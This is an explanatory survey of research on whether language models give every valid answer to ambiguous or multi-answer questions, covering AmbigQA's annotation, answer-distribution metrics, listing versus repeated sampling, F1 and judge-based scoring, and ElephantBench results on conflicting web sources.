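# Measuring whether language models give every valid answer to an ambiguous question

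## Questions with more than one correct answer

Many ordinary questions have more than one correct answer, but a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, usually gives just one. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with reference answers, which researchers use to grade models) also accept just one. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to measure whether a model can produce all the correct answers, and in what proportions. This is difficult partly because questions have multiple answers for different reasons, and partly because "producing all the answers" can mean at least three things.

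*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" as its running example. Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. Someone who asks this presumably has one film in mind, so only one of the two correct answers is useful to them. By contrast, *SimpleStrat* (Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues, 2024) uses the request "Name a US state", which has fifty correct answers, and the person asking doesn't care which one they get.

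### Where the extra answers come from

The snake question has several readings. Questions can be ambiguous in many ways, which Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, sort by what is missing. "What's the capital?" lacks a country. "The Giants" could be a football team or a baseball team. The First World War may have "broken out" on one date politically and on another militarily, and the "best" smartwatch depends on an unstated standard. Such ambiguity is common. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, found several plausible answers for over half of the Google queries they sampled.

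"Name a US state" has only one reading but fifty correct answers. It therefore calls for a different response than a question whose reading is unclear. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) distinguishes such cases by what the system should do. If the reading is unclear, it should ask the user what they meant. If any example will do (an animal that lives in the desert, say), it can simply give one. If it lacks the knowledge, it should hold back or look the answer up. The study compares these situations on 539 matched triplets. In each triplet, one version of the question has a single correct answer, another accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and a third leaves out so much that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification.

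Sources can also disagree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,094 questions on which web sources conflict. One concerns Mother Teresa's birth date, which some pages give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. At most one of these dates is true. Both count as correct answers only because the question is about the date that sources reported, and each date has respectable support.

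Different answers to a question can be correct under the same reading. "Rome" and "Italy" both correctly say where the Colosseum is, at different levels of detail. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, under which a question is ambiguous only if two of its valid answers cannot both be true under one reading. A question asking for the capital of Georgia meets this test because "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" are correct for different Georgias. The test excludes the Colosseum question, "Name a US state" (Ohio and Texas are both states), and 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous. A broader definition, which better suits the study of answer sets, counts any question that has more than one correct answer as worded, whatever the cause.

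The number of questions counted as ambiguous depends heavily on the definition. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of two benchmarks that pair questions with pictures, classifies 59% of the questions in one and 47% in the other as ambiguous. In each benchmark, the largest group of ambiguous questions doesn't specify a place or a level of geographical detail, such as whether the answer to where an animal lives should be "North America" or "United States". Lee and colleagues would presumably not count many of these as ambiguous.

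*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) classifies questions by both the size of their answer set and whether they are fully specified.

| | Underspecified | Correctly specified |
|---|---|---|
| Finite answer set | "Which continent is the most diverse?" | "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025" |
| Infinite answer set | "Why do people lie?" | "Write a poem about AI" |

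If a question has a finite number of valid answers, researchers can list them and count how many a model gives, but if the number is infinite, they first have to group the answers into types. For instance, mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, and Kirsten and colleagues count proof strategies instead of individual write-ups.

The distinction between underspecified and well-specified requests is less clear. Kirsten and colleagues classify a request for a story about a well-known chemist as underspecified, while *Why Don't You Know?* treats a request for a desert animal as well specified, though the two requests don't seem very different.

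Users often ask questions that have more than one correct answer. Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label 500 short English questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It labelled 75% of them as having more than one valid answer, with a countable number for 288 questions and infinitely many for 89. That share is probably an overestimate, because the labelling instructions counted a question as having several answers whenever different people could answer it differently.

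### Answer sets and distributions

The answer set of a question contains all its correct answers, with answers that mean the same thing counted once. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are one answer. Researchers call such a group of equivalent strings a semantic class.

A set records only which answers are correct, so representing their proportions requires a distribution. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) uses two. The model distribution, p, gives each semantic class the probability that the model produces it when it answers once. The target distribution, p\*, gives each class the probability it ought to have.

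One example question is "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" The correct answers are Elsa and Anna, with target probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, based on how often each name appears in a body of text. The question doesn't determine this split, and someone else could reasonably defend 0.5 for each. Suppose a model answers Elsa with probability 0.95, Anna with 0.04, and the incorrect answer Olaf (a snowman) with 0.01.

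The support of a distribution is the set of answers with more than zero probability. The target's support is Elsa and Anna, and the model's support also includes Olaf. In practice, "more than zero" has to mean "more than negligible", because a language model normally gives some tiny probability to every possible string, as Tang and colleagues note.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is and is calculated as H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over the answers. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, 0.69 when two answers share it equally and 3.91 when fifty do. The Frozen target has an entropy of 0.63 and the invented model has about 0.22, so the model's answers are much more concentrated than they should be.

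Entropy does not depend on which answer has which probability. If the target gives Anna 0.33 and Elsa 0.67, a model that gives Anna 0.67 and Elsa 0.33 has the same entropy. A measure that compares the two distributions answer by answer, such as the KL divergence, detects the difference. Tomov and colleagues call the target's entropy aleatoric uncertainty, meaning the spread among the correct answers. They call the KL divergence between target and model epistemic uncertainty, meaning the model's error.

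The set of correct answers is the same for every model, but which of them a model can give depends on what it knows. One model may have information about both Jungle Book films and another only about the 2016 one. If the second model never names Holloway, it lacks the knowledge to do so, but if the first never names him, there is some other cause. Tang and colleagues argue that the two models face different problems even though the question is the same.

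### Three meanings of "the full set"

The most direct test is listing, where the tester asks for all the answers and the model gives them in one response. In repeated sampling, the tester instead asks for a single answer in many separate conversations and checks whether every correct answer appears at least once. Recall, which some papers call coverage, is the share of the correct answers that the model has given. A stricter test requires the model to give each answer with the probability that a target distribution assigns to it.

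These tests can give very different results for the same model. Suppose the question is "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the correct answers are heat, fuel and oxygen, and the target probability is one third each. A hypothetical model always lists all three when asked for every component, so it passes the listing test. When asked for one, it answers heat with probability 0.98, and fuel and oxygen with probability 0.01 each. Whether it passes on recall depends on the number of samples, because ten samples will contain all three answers less than 1% of the time, a hundred about 40% of the time, and a thousand almost always. It fails on probabilities regardless of the number of samples, because heat has a probability of 98% instead of 33%.

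A model that matched the target would eventually reach full recall, since every correct answer would have some chance of appearing in each sample. This is the only case in which success on one test guarantees success on another, and full recall can take many samples. A model that gave each US state exactly 2% of the time would still miss six or seven of the fifty in 100 samples, on average. Matching the target also doesn't guarantee a complete list, because a request for a list is a different prompt. A model could give heat, fuel and oxygen equally often across samples and still stop after two when asked for a list.

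Some real models behave much like the invented one. When Kirsten and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 4 100 times for a short article about a well-known physicist, it wrote about Stephen Hawking every time. Across 36 such prompts covering six professions, taking ten separate samples per prompt produced 30 different valid names in total, while asking for ten responses at once produced 101.

Listing doesn't always work better than sampling, however. Tang and colleagues compared one list with 50 samples on 100 carefully checked questions. They scored both against the answers each model could give when the question specified one reading. They used F1, a score out of 100 that falls when answers are missing or wrong. GPT-5.5 scored higher with the list (68 against 62), while the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored higher with the samples (33 against 23).

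*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the starkest gap between the distribution a model describes and the answers it gives over repeated calls. GPT-4o was given a target of 70% A and 30% B and asked to draw one outcome per call. It answered A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. It could have copied those numbers from the prompt, but a gap also appeared on 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the prompt contained no such numbers. GPT-4o's single-call estimates of how the public had answered misplaced 22% of the probability, compared with 46% when separate calls, each in the persona of a different respondent, were pooled.

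Later training seems to explain a good part of this. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, and is the kind people normally use in chat. Requests for a random number allow a clean comparison between the two, because everyone agrees that each number should be equally likely.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probability of each number without sampling, for the base and instruct versions of 15 openly available models. All 15 spread their probability less evenly after instruction training. When the base version of Google's gemma-3-4b chose from 1 to 30, 13.5% of its probability would have had to move to make every number equally likely. For the instruct version, the figure was 96.6%, with nearly all its probability on 17.

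Ansari gave the base models two worked examples and the instruct models a chat request, so the prompt may explain some of the difference. Jang and colleagues mostly addressed this problem by holding the prompt fixed while shifting the weights of Qwen2.5 step by step from the base version to the instruct version. The misplaced probability, averaged over five targets, rose from 20% to 46%. Even the three base models they tested each misplaced 30% or more on both of the targets with five unequal options.

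### What single-answer scoring hides

A benchmark with one reference answer per question can mark a correct answer wrong. Huang and colleagues give the example of a trivia question about who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash answered Wagner, which counted as an error because the answer key lists Mendelssohn. Wagner wrote the tune known as "Here Comes the Bride", so his name is at least as good an answer as Mendelssohn's.

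Huang and colleagues ran a classifier over four popular benchmarks, and it labelled between 16% and 53% of the questions underspecified. They then had one model rewrite those questions so that only the intended reading remained, and another model answer them. GPT-4o's F1 on the HotpotQA benchmark rose from 35 to 52, and scores rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

These numbers are uncertain because the classifier got 77% of an expert-checked test set right, and the rewriting model could see the reference answer, so its rewrites may have made questions easier as well as clearer. Some of the misses attributed to ambiguity also look like ordinary mistakes. For example, one question depends on identifying the disease that killed Franz Liszt's father, probably typhoid, and Gemini credited the vaccine to Edward Jenner, who is famous for the smallpox vaccine.

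The opposite error, giving full marks for just one of the valid answers, is harder to notice. If "Scarlett Johansson" earns full marks, the score can't show whether the model has any information about the earlier film. The results of Pan and colleagues suggest how large this error can be. Kimi-K3, the best of their 32 models, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and only one on 45.3%, so a test that accepted either account would have scored it at nearly 98%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have scored 96% on the same test, although it gave both accounts on only 32% of the questions.

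## Human annotation: how AmbigQA records the valid answers

To check whether a model gives every correct answer, researchers need a list of those answers, and the most direct way to get one is to pay people to write it. Min and colleagues did this for 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. They called the task AmbigQA and the dataset AmbigNQ, but many later papers use "AmbigQA" for both.

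AmbigQA takes its questions from Natural Questions, an older benchmark that draws its answers from Wikipedia. Researchers who used Natural Questions assumed each question had one correct answer, but when five annotators answered each test question separately, any two gave matching answers only 49% of the time. Min and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to ambiguity.

AmbigNQ instead stores a list of pairs for each question, each containing an answer and a disambiguated rewrite, which is a minimally edited version of the question that has exactly one correct answer. To write it, an annotator has to state what separates one answer from another. The rewrites are also useful for testing what a model knows. Tang and colleagues, for example, asked a model each rewrite ten times and counted the model as able to give the answer only if at least nine of the replies agreed with it.

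### From a search query to a list of answers

One of the questions is "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" Its ambiguity is easy to miss. According to Wikipedia, the film premiered at the Odeon Leicester Square in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in British and American cinemas on 16 November. The AmbigNQ entry therefore has two rewritten questions, each paired with its own answer. The one that adds "at the Odeon Leicester Square" has the answer 4 November, and the one that adds "in cinemas" has the answer 16 November.

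The question's wording gives no sign of the earlier date, so an annotator has to read about the film to find it. This seems to be common. Min and colleagues trained a classifier to spot ambiguous questions from their wording alone, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more frequent label.

AmbigQA's annotators were full-time workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, in February and March 2020. For each development and test question, two workers separately searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer. A worker who found several answers rewrote the question to fit each one. If one answer had several names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan", the worker recorded them together as one answer. Workers could skip a question that was too subjective or too ambiguous ("When did the new tax cuts go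 into effect?"), so the most ambiguous questions are probably missing from the data.

A third worker, the validator, then looked at both lists and the Wikipedia pages the first two had opened. The validator could mark each list as correct or incorrect, or combine the valid parts into a new list. AmbigQA skipped this step when the two lists had identical answers, which happened for 37% of questions. The 10,036 training questions had one worker each and no validator.

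In the finished dataset, 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions have more than one answer, and 13% and 16% have at least four. The two splits differ at least partly because Natural Questions kept a question if anyone found a short answer to it. Five people tried to answer each test question and only one tried each development question, so more of the difficult questions remained in the test set. Only 47% of the training questions have more than one answer, presumably because a single worker annotated each one and found fewer answers than two would have.

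Min and colleagues also sorted 100 of the development questions by what makes them ambiguous. The shares add up to more than 100% because some questions fit several types.

| Type of ambiguity | Share | Example | Recorded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | The season in which Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy* | Season 5 (informally), season 7 (legally) |
| Which properties count | 27% | The number of episodes in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins* | 25, or 26 with a bonus episode |
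| Which person or thing | 23% | Clay Matthews's career total of sacks | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.), 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| What kind of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name" | Hillsong Live (the group), Brooke Ligertwood (its lead singer) |
| Which date | 13% | When the new *Family Guy* season comes out | One date for each of three seasons |
| Several questions in one | 3% | The British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement | Winston Churchill, Victor Hope |

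### Finding answers is harder than recognising them

Min and colleagues report that the two workers' lists had an average F1 of 60.8 when scored against each other. Agreement was much higher when two of the authors redid 50 validations, with an average F1 of 89.0 between their lists and the validators'.

If one worker lists both Harry Potter dates and the other lists only the cinema release, their F1 is 67. The average F1, 60.8, is lower, even though 37% of the questions had identical lists and so scored 100. The remaining questions must have averaged about 38.

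Some of this disagreement is only about wording. For another 39% of the questions, the validators accepted both lists although the lists weren't identical. For the remaining 24%, one worker had either missed an answer that the other found or included an invalid one.

Min and colleagues conclude from the higher figure, 89.0, that people mostly agree on which answers are valid. That seems right for answers somebody had already found, but the figure is weak evidence that the lists are complete. The authors were redoing the validators' task, so they presumably started from the same two lists and the same Wikipedia pages. If both original workers had overlooked a reading, the validator and the authors could easily have overlooked it too, and their agreement would have been just as high.

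The 60.8 gives a rough idea of how many answers might be missing. If each worker finds any given answer 61% of the time, independently of the other, both will miss it 0.39 × 0.39, or about 15%, of the time. The true share could be lower, because differences in wording reduce the 60.8, or higher, because two people are likely to miss the same obscure readings. Each training question had only one worker, so under the same assumption 39% of the answers would be missing.

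Direct checks have found fewer gaps, although none was a fresh search for all missing answers. Min and colleagues noticed that 29% of the development lists lacked the answer recorded in Natural Questions, and they examined 50 of these cases. Usually the older answer was wrong, out of date or worded differently, but in four cases AmbigNQ had missed a valid answer. One question asks in which year computers first had chips inside them. AmbigNQ lists only 1962, the year of a prototype, but 1974, when chips went into production machines, is also defensible. Lee and colleagues later checked 1,679 AmbigNQ questions by hand and added missing answers to 56 of them, or about 3%. That figure is probably an underestimate, because their main purpose was to relabel the questions as ambiguous or unambiguous.

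People also seem to accept readings readily when someone else shows them. In an experiment with ambiguous sentences, *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) found that 94% of annotators, on average, accepted all of the true readings, but they also judged the decoy readings plausible 47% of the time. A validator's approval may therefore let some invalid answers through, and it provides little information about missing answers.

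The clearest evidence of how hard the search is comes from *ASQA*, in which Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) turned AmbigNQ's pairs into paragraph-long answers. They thought a bare list often leaves the reader puzzled. For instance, France had two rulers in 1830, and AmbigNQ's pairs don't mention the revolution that replaced one with the other. They started with the 7,207 questions that at least one AmbigNQ worker had found ambiguous and removed 417 that had more than six pairs (one had 46). They removed another 474 because their own annotators doubted that the pairs were valid, although some of those doubts may have been misunderstandings. For the remaining 6,316 questions, 27 trained annotators wrote answers averaging 65 words.

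To grade a model's paragraph, Stelmakh and colleagues checked whether each short answer appeared in it and had a second model try to answer each rewritten question from it. The best system they tested, a version of Google's T5 model that could consult five retrieved passages, included 41% of the recorded answers. T5 is several generations old, so this result is now mainly of historical interest.

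For 200 of the questions, Stelmakh and colleagues asked annotators to write a paragraph answering each one without seeing AmbigNQ's question-answer pairs. These paragraphs contained 51.8% of the recorded answers, compared with 98.4% for annotators who saw the pairs. A program counted the answers by exact string matching, but human readers who didn't know the source of each paragraph got similar figures on 45 questions (52.7% and 94.3%), so wording doesn't explain the gap. The annotators had no special training for working without the pairs, and Stelmakh and colleagues describe the result as a conservative lower bound on what people can do. Even so, one person searching alone found only about half of the answers AmbigNQ's workers had found. The comparison also doesn't count valid answers that the new annotators found and AmbigNQ lacks.

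### Questions whose answers go out of date

The correct answer to "When does the new family guy season come out?" depends on when someone asks. Annotators could list a date for every season, so Min and colleagues had them rewrite such questions for up to three of the most recent events before 1 January 2018. The Family Guy question therefore has the answers 1 October 2017 (season 16), 25 September 2016 (season 15) and 27 September 2015 (season 14).

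A current model scored on this data would get zero for correctly giving the date of the newest season. To get full marks, it would have to list three dates from 2015 to 2017, which nobody asking the question in 2026 wants. The rewritten questions still have correct answers, because "When does family guy season 16 come out?" has the same answer as before, but those answers are no longer the right ones for the original question.

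The workers also applied the limit unevenly. One question is how many times CSK, an Indian cricket team, has reached the final of its league. The recorded answer is eight, but the eighth final took place in 2019, more than a year after the cut-off. A model that answered "eight, seven" lost marks for the second number, although seven had been correct until that final.

Lee and colleagues drew 2,000 questions from AmbigNQ and dropped 321 of them (16%) because their answers change over time. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that 24% of the original Natural Questions answers to time-sensitive questions were out of date by July 2025. Seven of the eight models they tested lost points on 10% to 16% of the time-sensitive questions because they gave the current answer and the answer key was out of date. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 24%, which may be inflated because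 they also used that model to extract the current answers from search results.

*CondAmbigQA* (2025), which introduces a competing dataset, claims that such benchmarks age because their makers didn't publish the version of Wikipedia that the annotators used. This seems like a minor problem for AmbigNQ. The annotation took place within two months, and Min and colleagues gave their own models a Wikipedia snapshot from 20 January 2020, so others can check most of the answers against text of about the right age. Publishing the annotators' version would make old answers easier to verify, but it wouldn't update them.

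### Repairing the lists by hand

Tang and colleagues built AmbigQA-HQ, a set of 100 questions with corrected lists of valid answers. They took 96 of the questions from AmbigQA and wrote the other four themselves.

They first asked whether the original wording of a question supports more than one answer. "When did the Ottoman Empire take over Palestine?" passed because the Ottomans took it over twice. So did the question of whether a red bell pepper is a fruit or a vegetable, since botanists and cooks classify it differently. They rejected a question about when and where the Winter Olympics began because the AmbigQA rewrites only split a two-part question into its parts. They also rejected "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", for which AmbigQA has separate rewrites for versions released in 2017, 2016 and June 2014. They argue that "latest" has only one answer and that adding a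 year changes the question. These rewrites seem to result from the three-event limit, so the instructions probably caused this error, rather than a careless worker.

Next, they checked every rewrite and answer. A valid rewrite must have exactly one answer, which must also correctly answer the original question. Rewrites with the same answer count as one. The following examples show the kinds of repair they made.

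| Question | AmbigQA | AmbigQA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the girl in ZZ Top's "Legs" video? | One rewrite for Wendy Frazier and one for three other women together | One rewrite for each of the four women |
| When did *The Haves and the Have Nots* start? | TV series (2013), stage play (2011) and three episodes from 2017 | TV series and stage play only |
| Who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart"? | Four rewrites for Jim Steinman and two for Bonnie Tyler | One rewrite for each |
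| When was the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre* movie made? | Filmed in July 1974 | Filmed in July and August 1973 |

Such repairs can change a model's score a great deal. A model that answered the second question with the dates of the series and the play would have 40% recall on the old list and 100% on the new one. The repair to the first question can lower recall. If a scorer treated the three women as different names for one answer, a model that named Frazier and any one of them would get 100% recall, but the same response would get 50% on the new list.

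Tang and colleagues added missing readings too, and models scored much higher on the resulting set, AmbigQA-HQ. When GPT-5.5 listed all the answers it could think of, its F1 was 68 on AmbigQA-HQ and 47 on 1,000 ambiguous questions from the original AmbigQA. The much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 41 and 25. Tang and colleagues think annotation errors in AmbigQA are the likely cause. This is plausible, but the two sets contain different questions, and the strictly selected ones in AmbigQA-HQ may be easier. Scoring the same 96 questions against both the old and new answer lists would distinguish between the two explanations.

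Even with only 100 questions and a manual check of each, Tang and colleagues say that they can't guarantee complete coverage.

### Disagreement about what counts as ambiguous

Some of AmbigNQ's problems would remain even if its workers had been more careful. Huang and colleagues decided against using the dataset as a main source of labelled examples for their study of underspecified questions, partly because they thought workers had applied different thresholds for calling a question ambiguous. Their other reason was that workers who search Wikipedia for every plausible answer will find ambiguity that isn't apparent from the question itself. They did include some AmbigNQ questions in a small test set, after checking them by hand.

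They used a classifier, the language model Qwen3-4B, instead of workers. It flagged the fewest questions in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions (15.9%), and the most in FRAMES, whose questions often require combining several facts (53.4%). A single classifier treats every dataset the same way, but this one was wrong 29% of the time on the larger of Huang and colleagues' two test sets (855 questions). That error rate is nearly twice the share of TriviaQA questions it flagged, so the true shares could be quite different.

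A label of this kind also doesn't list the valid answers. For the trivia question about the composer of "The Wedding March", the classifier produced three readings. Two referred to real pieces by Wagner and Mendelssohn. The third was "Here Comes the Bride" from a 1935 film of *The Wizard of Oz*, which it appears to have made up.

Lee and colleagues kept the human answers but applied a stricter test for ambiguity, relabelling 206 AmbigNQ questions as unambiguous and 15 as ambiguous. One of the 206 is about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine. AmbigNQ lists a peak, a state and a country as separate answers, though all three describe the same place. Lee and colleagues also merge answers that describe different aspects of one thing, such as a band and its vocalist, whereas AmbigNQ counts these as two answers and has a category for such cases.

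The choice of rule affects measured recall. A model that gives only the band has full recall under one rule and half under the other. Under AmbigNQ's broader rule, some "missing" answers will probably just be less specific versions of what the model said.

People can disagree even when they apply the same instructions to the same question. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021), a report on a contest between question-answering systems, describes a question that all three human raters considered ambiguous. They disagreed about which readings were valid, and gave three different ratings to "Pittsburgh Steelers", the correct answer under one reading. The report concludes that plausibility is "not binary" and often depends on what a rater thinks the questioner meant. If so, people can't produce a definitive list by searching more, because they would still disagree about which answers belong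 on it.

The finding that many questions have several valid answers is much more secure. Lee and colleagues' counts imply that AmbigNQ had recorded about 600 of their 1,679 questions as ambiguous. About two thirds of these stayed ambiguous under the stricter test, even after questions whose answers change over time were removed. Each question that stayed ambiguous has at least two incompatible answers that a person found and others checked, even if its list is missing other valid answers.

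### Valid answers without probabilities

Min and colleagues define the task as finding "equally plausible" answers, but they never measured plausibility. They asked workers to decide whether an answer belonged on the list, but not to estimate how likely someone typing the question was to want it.

In some cases, the answers clearly aren't equally plausible. Most people who ask when a Harry Potter film came out presumably want the date they could have seen it, not the date of its London premiere. Min and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. They looked at 15 questions for which their model gave just one of several recorded answers. In four cases, they thought the model had arguably picked the most likely answer. For example, a question about who "did" a song could mean its famous performer or its little-known writer. In the other 11, they found it hard to argue for one answer over the rest,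 so equal plausibility may be a fair approximation for many questions. However, the sample is small and was judged by the people who built the dataset, so it can't establish that.

Suppose a model answers 16 November in 95 of 100 separate conversations and 4 November in the other five. Comparing these answers with AmbigNQ shows that both dates are valid and that the model can produce both. We can't tell from AmbigNQ whether 95% is too high, because an equal split is only an assumption and 95% of people might well want the cinema date. Researchers who need probabilities have to get them elsewhere. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes AmbigQA\*, a later version of the dataset that takes them from how often each answer appears alongside the question's keywords in large bodies of text.

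## Tests that ask a model to list every answer

In a listing test, the tester only compares the model's list with the recorded one, so the test doesn't need the probabilities that AmbigNQ lacks. The tester does need a way to score the list and a rule for when two differently worded answers count as the same. Even with both, a short list is hard to interpret, because the model may not have learned the missing answers, or may have learned them but fail to produce them when asked this way.

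### Scoring a list

Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model gave. Suppose the question is "Which moon of Jupiter did Galileo discover?", which has four correct answers: Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto. A model asked for all of them lists Io, Europa and Titan. Titan orbits Saturn, so two of the three answers are correct and precision is 0.67. The model gave two of the four correct answers, so recall is 0.50.

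Either number is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A model that names only Io has perfect precision, and one that lists every moon in the solar system has perfect recall. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The list above has an F1 of 0.57. Exact set match is stricter, because it gives credit only if the list contains all the correct answers and nothing else. The list above fails, and so would a list of Io, Europa and Ganymede, which has an F1 of 0.86.

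F1 penalises a missing answer and a wrong one by similar amounts. Leaving out one of the four moons gives 0.86, and adding Titan to the complete list gives 0.89. Two models with the same F1 can therefore make different mistakes, so precision and recall are worth reporting as well.

### Deciding when two answers match

All these scores depend on what counts as a match. Min and colleagues compared strings, so a model's answer counts only if it matches one of the wordings that AmbigNQ records. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it rejects any correct wording that the annotators didn't think of. A scorer also has to merge duplicate answers first. Otherwise, under the formula as Min and colleagues print it, a model that lists both "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" gets credit twice, which would put its recall at 200% if Jordan were the only answer.

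The main alternative is to have a second language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) did this for 9,045 questions with three to ten answers each, all drawn from Wikipedia tables. A program splits the tested model's list into items and pairs each with at most one recorded answer, choosing the pairs that share the most words. The judge then marks each pair as correct or incorrect.

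A judge can accept "NE Patriots" for "New England Patriots", which an exact string match would reject. It can also reject an answer that has the wrong year but otherwise matches the recorded one word for word, though a score based on word overlap would probably accept it. The best model on ListQA, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 60.7 with the judge and 68.5 with word overlap. The scoring method can also change which model ranks higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash with the judge (40.1 to 38.3) but lower with word overlap (38.8 to 43.3).

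The judge's scores agreed closely with those of human graders on 571 responses (a correlation of 0.965), so they are probably the better guide. But some of the judge's rules are debatable. For example, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran instruct it to mark an answer wrong if it includes details that the recorded answer can't confirm, so a model can lose marks for adding something true.

If the answers are programs, the scorer can run them and compare the results. Tang and colleagues tested models on 96 ambiguous database requests, where each reading of a request calls for a different query. Two queries count as the same answer if they return the same information, even if they are written differently. This largely avoids disputes about wording, although two queries with different meanings can happen to return the same rows.

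Running a program also requires something to check its results against, and a poor check can reject correct answers. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model write tests for 164 programming problems. Those tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the solutions that a much more thorough set of tests had shown to be correct. The usual fault was a sensible input paired with the wrong expected output.

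### ElephantBench: questions on which sources disagree

In August 2026, Pan and colleagues published ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions on conflicting web sources. The test is closed-book, so the model must answer from what it learned in training, without documents or search tools.

Pan and colleagues wanted facts that models had rarely seen, so they started with web pages that a standard quality filter discards. A language model looked for pairs of pages that gave incompatible values for the same thing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrote questions from 4,127 of these conflicts. Another model then searched the web for independent support for both answers, and human reviewers checked what remained. Many conflicts appear in more than one question, so the final questions cover only 402 separate conflicts and are less varied than their number suggests.

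The prompt told each model to give all the values it could recall if reputable sources differed. If it knew only one value, it was to give that one, and if it knew none, it was to admit this. The prompt didn't reveal that every question had two recorded answers. GPT-5.6-Sol graded the responses on three levels:

- Complete recall: the response gives both accounts and nothing incorrect.
- Partial recall: the response gives one account and nothing incorrect.
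- Failed recall: the response gives neither account, or includes an incorrect answer.

The table shows half of the 32 models.

| Model | Complete (%) | Partial (%) | Failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4 | 45.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50.4 | 47.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 48.6 | 49.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 45.0 | 52.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 44.2 | 50.5 | 5.4 |
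| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 37.8 | 56.1 | 6.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.3 | 57.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3 | 59.2 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.0 | 64.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5 | 53.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.0 | 55.9 | 23.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.9 | 58.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 46.3 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7 | 17.0 | 81.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1.4 | 24.3 | 74.3 |

These scores date from August 2026, and developers have released newer models since. The strongest models failed outright on only 2% to 3% of the questions, but even the best gave both accounts for barely half of them. The test has 402 underlying conflicts, so Kimi-K3's two-point lead is too small to mean much.

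GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the questions, graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, so it could have favoured its own answers. It finished fifth, and there is no obvious sign that it did. Three graduate students also graded responses from four of the models. They agreed with GPT-5.6-Sol on 90% to 93% of those responses, and their figures for complete recall were 1.4 points lower on average.

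The recorded answers are a bigger concern. On 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both recorded answers. Pan and colleagues treat this as a blind spot the models share, but some of their examples suggest a different explanation. One question asks how many New Zealand members of parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading. The recorded answers are 78, the count in early reports, and 80, the corrected count. A model that answers only 80 gets partial credit, although leaving out the superseded count seems reasonable.

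Another question asks when the game *Kingdom Hearts Re:coded* came out in Europe. One source gives 14 January 2011 for Europe. The other gives 11 January for "the west", but that was the North American date, so a model is right to leave it out. Nobody has measured how many of the 206 questions have problems like these, so the highest score a perfect model could reach is unknown and probably below 100%.

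### Size, reasoning and how often a fact appears

Larger models do much better on ElephantBench. Across the Qwen3.5 family, complete recall rose from 1.7% for the model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) to 32.3% for the one with 397 billion. Failed recall fell from 81.4% to 8.5%. But partial recall more than tripled, from 17.0% to 59.2%, so on many questions where the smaller model gave neither account, the larger one gave only one of the two.

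Size isn't the only factor. Qwen3.5-9B gave both accounts slightly more often than Gemma-4-31B, which has over three times as many parameters. Qwen3.6-27B scored 10.2%, about half the older Qwen3.5-27B's 19.5%.

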